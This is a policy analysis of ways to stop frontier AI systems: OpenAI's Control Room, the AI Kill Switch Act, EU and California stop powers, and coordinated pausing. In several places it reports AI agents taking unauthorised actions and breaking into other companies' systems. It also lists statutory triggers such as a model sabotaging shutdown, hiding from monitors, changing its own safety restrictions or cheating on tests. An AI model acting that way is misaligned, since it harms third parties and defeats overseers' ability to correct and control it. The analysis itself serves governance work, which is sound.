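However, stopping one job is not enough when many share the same weakness. OpenAI stopped one run on September 20, then had to pause the rest because they relied on the same kinds of safeguards. Control Room could have stopped the first run faster, but OpenAI would still have needed to find the shared fault and decide when the other work could resume.

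The opposing worry is that a company will accept more danger because it expects to stop its models in time. Suppose it approves a job only if the expected harm is at most 1 unit. If a breach would cause 100 units of harm, the company can accept a 1 per cent chance of one. If it believes that a quick stop would reduce the harm to 10 units, it can accept a 10 per cent chance. It would then have ten times as many breaches for the same expected harm. If the stop failed and each breach caused the full 100 units, the expected harm would be ten times the company's limit.

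OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases but says they "give us greater confidence to safely move forward". Roetzer, a commentator quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, complained that AI companies planned to keep training more powerful models and get better at monitoring their misbehaviour instead of removing it. That is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which also changed how it trained its models, but the company does rely heavily on monitoring and containment because it cannot yet fully trust its models' alignment.

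There is little evidence so far that Control Room has led OpenAI to take greater risks. The company kept its frontier models off the live internet and held back one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it made both decisions before it announced Control Room, so they don't show how the system will affect later decisions. Figures on false alarms and on how often staff stopped a job would show whether staff had become more willing to intervene. To test whether Control Room had led OpenAI to take greater risks, an outside reviewer would need to see whether the company had approved jobs that it would have rejected without the system.

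OpenAI could best limit the danger through the safety cases. It could require each one to be based on a stop time of nearly three hours, as in September, and approve the job only if the risk would still be acceptable. Staff could then use Control Room as early as they liked, but researchers could not use its 35-second limit to justify a more dangerous experiment.

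## Legal powers to order a stop

No US law required OpenAI to build Control Room, and according to Perez, no US law or order written for AI lets officials halt a running model. The government therefore used an export law against Fable 5 in June 2026. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a power specifically for halting AI models. The EU already has such a power over general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026. Both the bill and the EU law specify who may order a stop, but neither sets a condition for the model's return.

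### Which companies and models the bill would cover

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 US House bill, would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, priced at US cloud rates. It would cover companies that run such a system, or a product containing one, and offer it to others through an API or hosted service, if they earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue would count toward that total, so a developer could not avoid the bill by splitting itself up. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. These terms come from a version published by Representative Lieu's office and dated July 13, ten days before he introduced the bill.

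The definition includes products built on a model, so it could also cover cloud companies and the largest operators. However, an order to an operator would stop only that operator's own product.

The revenue test is ambiguous for new models. If it means revenue from one system, a model launched in June would not be covered until at least the following January, because it earned nothing the year before. If it means revenue from all of a company's systems of this size, Anthropic and OpenAI easily qualify. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, and could settle the question then.

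### From an incident to an order

The bill would require Homeland Security to write rules making each company keep the ability to stop a model producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including slowing the model, disabling one capability, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this set a "deployment-corrections framework", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023.

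The fallback appears only in that list of things to consider, so the department could require a company to be able to shut down its model without requiring it to arrange a replacement for anyone. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, which might lead it to require fallbacks for power grids or hospitals but not for ordinary businesses.

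The government could issue an order only after what the bill calls a covered incident, which must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. An incident qualifies if the AI system:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
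- pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its weights without permission.

Only the third kind of incident requires serious harm. The fourth, read literally, could include a coding agent that cheats to pass a software test, which seems too minor to justify a federal emergency order. Any order must be proportionate to the incident, so officials could respond to a minor case with a mild measure or none. But a company would still have to decide which of many small failures it had to report.

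The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If they concluded that an incident had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, because the bill would not give officials access to its servers.

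The emergency power depends on the company's own report, and fifteen days is a long time to wait for it. An agent can break into another company's systems and finish well before then. Officials might hear sooner from a victim or the press, but the victim may not know whose model was responsible. The Secretary also can't issue an emergency order until an incident has happened. The bill mentions a "credible risk" of an incident when it describes the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare, but such a risk isn't grounds for an emergency order.

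### What would happen after an order

The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance through an audit, inspection or other review, and send Congress a report on the incident. Preserving the weights would make it possible to redeploy the model later and help investigators find out what went wrong. But operators would learn of the order only after it was issued, as they did with Fable 5.

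A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. This process would take at most a week, much less than the 18 days that the export controls on Fable 5 lasted, but the Secretary would be reviewing their own decision. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

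The bill sets no conditions for restarting a model and no expiry date for an order. The Secretary could presumably lift an order but would not have to tell the company what to fix. Like Anthropic's customers in June, operators would have little idea how long to wait.

A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, although minor ones would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in July comes to about $178 million a day, so it could afford even the higher fine. But Fable 5 probably brought in only about $7 billion of the annualised total, or $19 million a day, so the maximum fine would have removed roughly all the revenue from keeping that model online. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to intervene.

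### Where the bill stands

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking website, lists no recorded votes and eleven cosponsors who had joined by October 5, two of them Republicans.

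If time runs out, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Their chances may then be better, because Democrats will control both chambers and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on December 4 about which ideas would reach a final law, though the proposals included a duty to preserve a kill switch. President Trump, who could veto a bill, has resisted measures that might slow the industry.

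### Two events the bill might not reach

Reps. Lieu and Moran claim that their bill to require a kill switch addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 suspension and the July attack on Hugging Face (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but the bill's text fits neither event well.

Homeland Security would probably have had no basis for an order on June 12. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and the model then did what they asked, but it did not resist a shutdown, hide from a monitor or cause $100 million in damage. The researchers were presumably carrying out structured testing, which the bill excludes, so the bypass would probably not count even if a lawyer could argue that a model helping an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The government feared that somebody else might misuse the model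 later, which is a risk rather than an incident.

Officials could still have used the export law, because the bill does not restrict other powers. But if Homeland Security had been able to act, it could have chosen a narrower measure, such as disabling the model's security features or suspending suspicious accounts. Neither measure would have required Anthropic to check users' nationality.

The Hugging Face attack looks more like the loss of control that the sponsors describe. But Broadband Breakfast points out that it began during an internal test with an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill also excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which it leaves undefined. The attack arguably stopped being a test when the agents reached another company's servers, but that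 argument is weaker against the undefined exclusion.

Officials would also have needed to know which company to give the order to. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. By then the attack was over, though officials could still have stopped further tests.

Lawmakers could close part of this gap by removing the testing exclusion whenever a test affects someone else's systems. They would also need to cover models that a company uses only internally. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after the attack, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add AI containment rules to a different bill. He became a cosponsor of Lieu's bill in September.

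### What the EU can order

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. Article 20 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. Article 26 requires operators to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply in December 2026.

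Article 79 of the Act allows national authorities to require a company to withdraw or recall a system. Perez complains that the Act doesn't specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. The first part of that criticism seems too harsh given Article 79, but the complaint about resumption is fair. A company can infer that it must make the system comply with the Act, but a system that has harmed people may need more than that before it is safe to restart.

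Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article calls this a request, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $65 billion, 3 per cent is nearly $2 billion. A company defying an American order would reach that amount after 97 days of fines at the maximum daily rate.

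The Commission may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider, and can make the provider's promises binding instead of restricting the model. OpenAI also negotiated a list of changes with Italy's regulator in 2023, but only after the regulator had issued its order. A dialogue gives a developer time to repair a fault while customers keep their service, but it is much less suitable when attackers are already exploiting the fault.

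The EU's power could have been applied to Fable 5 more easily than the American bill's, because the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk once an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern, without waiting for an incident. The Commission would probably have had no more power over the Hugging Face test than Homeland Security, since the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market.

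### California and the rival federal bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In November 2026 he promoted a similar idea. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes recommendations from an expert panel he had convened. They would require developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

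The panel also wanted companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the 15 days California now allows. That would give officials a better chance of hearing about an incident while they could still act.

California's proposal comes closer to a restart rule than Lieu's bill does. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. They would then have to investigate and update their safety guidance. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The proposal is not binding unless California's legislators pass it. Lieu's bill contains no general ban on state AI laws, so a developer could eventually face separate stop orders from California and the federal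 government.

Anthropic's draft for a federal law would have made a stop much harder to order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to seek a stop, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order one.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Anthropic's draft | California's recommendations |
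|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | State officials |
| Grounds for a stop | An incident that has already happened | The Commission considers a stop necessary and appropriate | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing control |
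| Role of the courts | Review afterwards | Review afterwards | Approval beforehand | Review afterwards |
| Status in December 2026 | In committee | Enforceable | Private draft | Needs legislation |

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would have heard the company's evidence that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and Fable 5 would have stayed online until the judge ruled. That would have protected customers from a hasty order, but if the model was dangerous, attackers could have used it until the ruling. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic had an interest in limiting a power that the government had just used against it.

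Anthropic agreed to revise its leaked draft of an AI safety bill after safety advocates objected (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published a new outline that would give the government authority to block models that testing shows to be unsafe (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

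*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would embed government testers in AI companies and give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt models. That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. For more than a year, officials might therefore have to use it without the standards and test results needed to judge whether a model was dangerous.

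### What stopped harmful AI in the past

These proposals are based on the assumption that somebody needs more power to stop AI systems. Perez tested this assumption with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of categories, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently sort the other 1,400. For each incident, the models assessed whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether it could have been stopped.

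Perez counted 1,213 incidents after removing those in which AI was incidental. In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from companies' own decisions, 58 from government orders, 41 from court orders, 34 from platforms or cloud companies cutting off a system, and 32 from a technical mechanism inside the system, the nearest thing to a literal kill switch.

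The study found no case in which a stop would have been impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either the technology to stop it or the authority to do so was missing. Perez classed 506 of these gaps as legal and 126 as technical.

The missing element was legal in 92 per cent of cases of economic harm but only 20 per cent of cases of physical harm, and in just 14 per cent of cases involving systems that acted with little supervision. On these figures, an emergency power would do little about autonomous systems unless companies also had to maintain working shutdown mechanisms, as Lieu's bill would require. But only 35 unstopped incidents with a missing element involved such systems, and most of the technical gaps among them concerned vehicles and robots. Six involved software agents, too few to conclude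 much about the models the bill covers.

The 80 per cent figure is not the chance that a dangerous AI system will keep running, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Perez also did not count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. For example, when a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted this as no stop.

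The division between legal and technical gaps is even less certain. Perez classed deepfakes and similar material on online platforms as legal gaps, but also accepted that platforms cannot reliably screen such material in advance. Classing those cases as technical could greatly reduce the share of legal gaps.

The two models agreed in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements under a written procedure. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five in which both appeared to have made the same mistake.

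Perez also examined forty laws, policies and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart. Lieu's bill would help with preservation by requiring companies to keep weights and records, but it would do less about coordination, since a stop by one company may leave an agent running on somebody else's machines. Perez therefore wants companies to be able to stop an agent at several points, and wants governments to have emergency power over the infrastructure it runs on.

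### Whether companies would hide incidents

A company that reports an incident under Lieu's bill gives the government the evidence it needs to shut down the company's product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report brings a one-in-five chance of an order that would cost the company $300 million, so reporting costs $60 million on average. If the company hides the incident for 100 days past the deadline and officials find out, it could be fined $200 million and would still face the same chance of an order. A company that cared only about money would hide the incident if it thought the chance of discovery was below about 23 per cent.

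The bill gives companies some reasons to report. Officials would have to consider voluntary disclosure and good faith when setting a fine, and they would keep non-public information confidential. But the bill provides for an audit only after an order, and it doesn't protect employees who report violations. The 15 days also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident, which gives it an incentive not to look very hard for incidents. Regular outside inspections would reduce this incentive by making discovery more likely.

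Because the reports are confidential, customers, unlike investors in money market funds, would not know that the trigger was close to being met. The trigger itself is therefore unlikely to start a rush to exit. Customers might still leave after news of a serious incident, whether or not the law allowed the government to respond.

Companies may be more willing to suspend their own models once officials can order them to. A company that does so after an incident can argue that no order is needed, and so keep control of the restart. A government source made a similar point about Anthropic in June. Voluntary stops were the most common kind in Perez's data, so a law that gives officials this power could have more effect by encouraging voluntary stops than through the orders officials issue.

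### Staying outside the law

A company earning slightly less than $500 million from a large model would have a reason to limit its sales. This incentive is unlikely to affect the leading developers, which earn far more, but it could discourage a smaller rival from growing. The Secretary could reduce the problem by introducing lighter duties for companies below the threshold.

A developer might also avoid the bill by publishing a model's weights without offering a hosted service. The bill covers companies that provide access through an API, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", and a download probably does not count. That would give developers a reason to choose the one form of release that nobody can reverse. When updating the definitions, the Secretary must consider how companies make weights available, but an order to the developer would not affect copies already downloaded.

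An American developer would have little reason to leave the United States, because it would lose its home market. It is more likely to delay a launch in Europe, since it can still sell to the rest of the world. Google may have done this with Bard in 2023.

### What supporters and critics can show

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but this is not evidence that the capability would work. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that developers able to shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers. This is plausible for banks and hospitals, which might refuse to use an agent they could not stop. But Beall gives no figures, and if customers valued this ability that much, developers would have a good reason to provide it without a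 law.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that under the bill, companies may do only what the government requires and stop competing on safety. He also thinks officials would be more likely to misuse the power to order a stop than to stop an attack in time. He compares the bill to the approvals and paperwork that he blames for holding back America's commercial drone industry.

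The drone comparison fits the MONITOR Act better than Lieu's bill, under which a developer could release a model without asking permission. Thierer's doubt about speed is more convincing, given the 15-day reporting period and the four days it took OpenAI to identify its own agents. His fear of misuse also has some support from 2026, when officials used existing laws in ways that courts and export experts questioned. But they did so without a dedicated law, so those cases don't show that Lieu's bill would make misuse more common.

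Neither side offers data on hidden incidents, companies staying below the threshold or developers leaving a market. There is better evidence that unclear orders drive customers away. Some defence contractors began dropping Claude before they knew what Hegseth's ban covered. A law requiring the government to define an order's scope and tell operators how it affects them could prevent some customers from leaving.

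That benefit would be smaller for a model that is switched off completely. Operators would know immediately that they had lost it, but would mainly be unsure how long the stop would last. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern about business continuity within days of the bill's introduction. Congress could address this concern by making every order expire after, say, 14 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new evidence and a written list of what the developer still had to fix.

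## Coordinated pausing and the release holds of 2026

While these bills waited in Congress, two leading developers voluntarily held back new models. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and in November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models, the industry's term for a developer's most capable models. Customers kept everything they were already using, so they had no urgent reason to leave. The risk for the developers was that rivals would carry on and overtake them. Three years earlier, researchers had proposed avoiding this by having all the leading developers pause together.

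### How a coordinated pause would work

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out a scheme in five steps:

1. A developer or an outside auditor tests a frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to make biological weapons.
2. If the model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any that people already use, and stops publishing related research.
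3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models in the same way.
4. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Coordinated pausing stops work only after a particular model has failed its tests, whereas a general moratorium would stop all frontier work regardless of test results. Alaga and Schuett want coordinated pauses to be rare.

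The second and third steps go well beyond a release hold because they apply to models already in service. An operator could lose access to a model because another company's model had failed a test. A second supplier would be a poor fallback, since it might have to pause too. The operator would have to use an older model not considered similar to the one that failed, an open-weight copy, or a model from a developer outside the scheme. Rivals therefore gain much less from a coordinated pause than from a lone one, but customers also lose some of the alternatives they could otherwise use during a suspension.

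Alaga and Schuett leave the definition of a "similar" model for later research, but suggest comparing models' designs, sizes, training data or computing power. The definition matters because a narrow one could leave an equally dangerous model running, and a broad one could take most of the best models off the market at once.

They also do not specify how badly a model must do to fail. In a survey they cite, 93 per cent of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. The word "sufficiently" makes that easy to agree with. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government both had the results of Amazon's tests on Fable 5, but disagreed about whether the results justified a stop.

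### Four ways to make developers pause

The paper offers four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can make a developer comply.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though employees may blow the whistle | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers, with financial penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
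| Mutual auditor | A contract between each developer and the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Pausing requirement | The law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest to arrange, but Alaga and Schuett like it least. Developers would choose their own tests and might, deliberately or not, design ones that their models would pass. Publishing a bad result would invite criticism, so companies would have a reason to withhold it. Even one developer that ignored the pressure to pause might cause severe harm.

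A contract would add a penalty for breaking the promise, although a developer could still break it and pay. The paper says that companies probably wouldn't sign one, and that a shared auditor is the most promising compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. The auditor would run the same tests on all the models and see enough of each company's work to notice some violations. But developers would have to give one organisation the power to halt work worth billions of dollars, and would probably agree only if their main competitors did too.

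If several auditors could each trigger a pause, a developer that had fallen behind might want its own model to fail so that everyone else would have to wait. Amazon's report on Fable 5 raised a similar concern about motives.

Competition law is a further obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a pausing agreement would do that, even if its purpose is safety. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They imagine this would avoid the problem, but say they are not experts in competition law. Separate agreements may not be enough, because US courts have sometimes treated rivals' separate deals with a shared middleman as a conspiracy among the rivals. A government exemption would be safer, and other industries have received them for matters of public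 importance.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers have each finished a model whose safety is uncertain, and each must choose whether to hold or release it. The table uses invented numbers to show what the first developer gets, and the second faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 1 |
| Release | 4 | 2 |

Each developer gets 3 if both hold and 2 if both release, because they then share the market and both face the risk of an accident. If only one releases, it takes the customers and gets 4, while the other gets 1.

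The first developer gains 1 by releasing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds and 2 instead of 1 if the rival releases. The same is true for the rival, so both release, although both would prefer that neither had. Telling each that the other intends to hold doesn't help, because each would still gain by releasing. The customers in the earlier example, by contrast, had no reason to leave if they expected the others to stay.

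Holding is worthwhile only if the expected penalty for releasing, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 1. A penalty of 1.5 therefore requires a chance of detection above two thirds, and a penalty of 5 requires one above one fifth. A contract or a law can raise the penalty, while an auditor mainly raises the chance of detection.

Rewards for holding have the same effect as penalties for releasing. If a developer that held gained recruits and customers worth 0.4, the expected penalty would need to exceed only 0.6. A penalty of 1.5 would then be enough if the detection rate were above 40 per cent.

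It is easy to detect when a developer breaks a promise not to release a model, because everyone can see a release, but much harder to detect when it breaks a promise not to train one or use it internally. A promise to hold releases could therefore work with little inspection, but it would leave developers free to do most of their competing in private.

The game fits best when people other than the developer bear most of the harm from a bad model. If a model annoys or endangers the developer's own customers, releasing it may hurt the developer more than it helps, in which case the developer will hold it back without any agreement.

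### What became of the promises

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies for their frontier models, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. These commitments were closest to the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Each company judged its own models, and none had to pause if another company's model failed a test.

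In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its policy a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the game above, this amounts to refusing to hold when a close rival might release. The position is candid, but the exception covers most situations in which a promise to pause would matter, because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

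Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thought its policies had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from existing chatbots, which people have used to commit fraud and write malware.

In July, employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a letter calling for slower development. It put pressure on their employers but could not bind them. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, found the letter a little vague about how to use the extra time. He wanted it spent on understanding how models work inside, building up independent auditors and automating safety research.

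At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet certain security conditions before returning to its old work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

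On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing a three-part plan. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside their offices with nearly the same access as employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first part. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out, that commitment lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't make it slow down.

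The second part ran into the difficulty that Alaga and Schuett had foreseen. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and wanted the US government to exempt them from competition law. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

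Evaluators can raise the chance of detecting a broken promise, but in the autumn of 2026 the developers had made no joint promise for them to check. By late November, METR, SecureBio and Accenture had people inside Anthropic, but evaluators' access was limited. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators everything that employees could see, partly to protect intellectual property. On November 5, METR published a review of Anthropic's rate of progress, from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

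### What the companies held back

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. News of the decision came out on September 28, before the public release planned for October. No agreement required OpenAI to hold the release, but it had a commercial reason to do so, since a business may not want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Customers could still use the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

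Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first, but it did not halt the rest of the Gemini 4 series. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the pacing debate, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and November 18. Google said that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google had safety problems too. In September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May.

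Anthropic made its announcement on November 30, in a second essay by Amodei. Some news reports confused the measures in the essay. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay in releasing a finished model, but the passages that it and others quote from the essay describe several separate delays.

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Purpose |
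|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | To block dangerous requests more reliably |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights from theft and improve alignment |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | To keep people involved in AI development |

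The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Customers probably could not have used the delayed model for months anyway. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The release hold has no end date. In the essay, Amodei tied it only to better misuse classifiers, such as the one Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned.

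Anthropic kept its existing models on sale. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, with Mythos restricted to vetted organisations. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC that the company had "called for pacing, not pausing". Operators using these models did not have to change anything, but they could not plan around the next one because Anthropic had not said how much better the classifiers needed to be.

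A release hold doesn't necessarily slow a developer down, because its staff may still be able to use the finished model to build the next one faster. Freedom Bunker relays a report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than any they had sold. Limits on internal use therefore affect the race between developers more than the release hold does.

Even these limits are fairly loose. The 14-day wait exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody has promised to verify the wait or publish a log of which jobs used the new model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the wait an experiment and a small first step. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer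 to wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend that period.

Amodei considered two ways for a government to slow the whole industry. It could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training and release of models above certain levels of ability until their safeguards catch up. He preferred the second because it rewards a company for making its technology safer. A limit on computing power would apply equally to careful and careless developers, although it might be easier to check.

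On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it, and they asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, the statement gave no measurable threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Without a threshold, two companies could make this commitment and still disagree about when it required them to stop.

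### Whether investors punished the delay

Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, to close at $106.45 on November 30, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise suggests that investors don't punish developers when they slow down alone.

The shares' 16 per cent gain that day may have had nothing to do with the delay, so it cannot show that investors liked it. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global share indexes at the close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. The shares had been up by about 7 per cent in the morning. They had also traded for less than two weeks and were very volatile. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day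 of trading, November 19, and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. That fall of about a third happened without a new pause.

Part of the news had also been public since October 26, when Anthropic published its prospectus for people considering buying its shares. In it, the company said that it had postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month. It listed this among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The shares were not trading yet, so there was no share price to show how investors first reacted.

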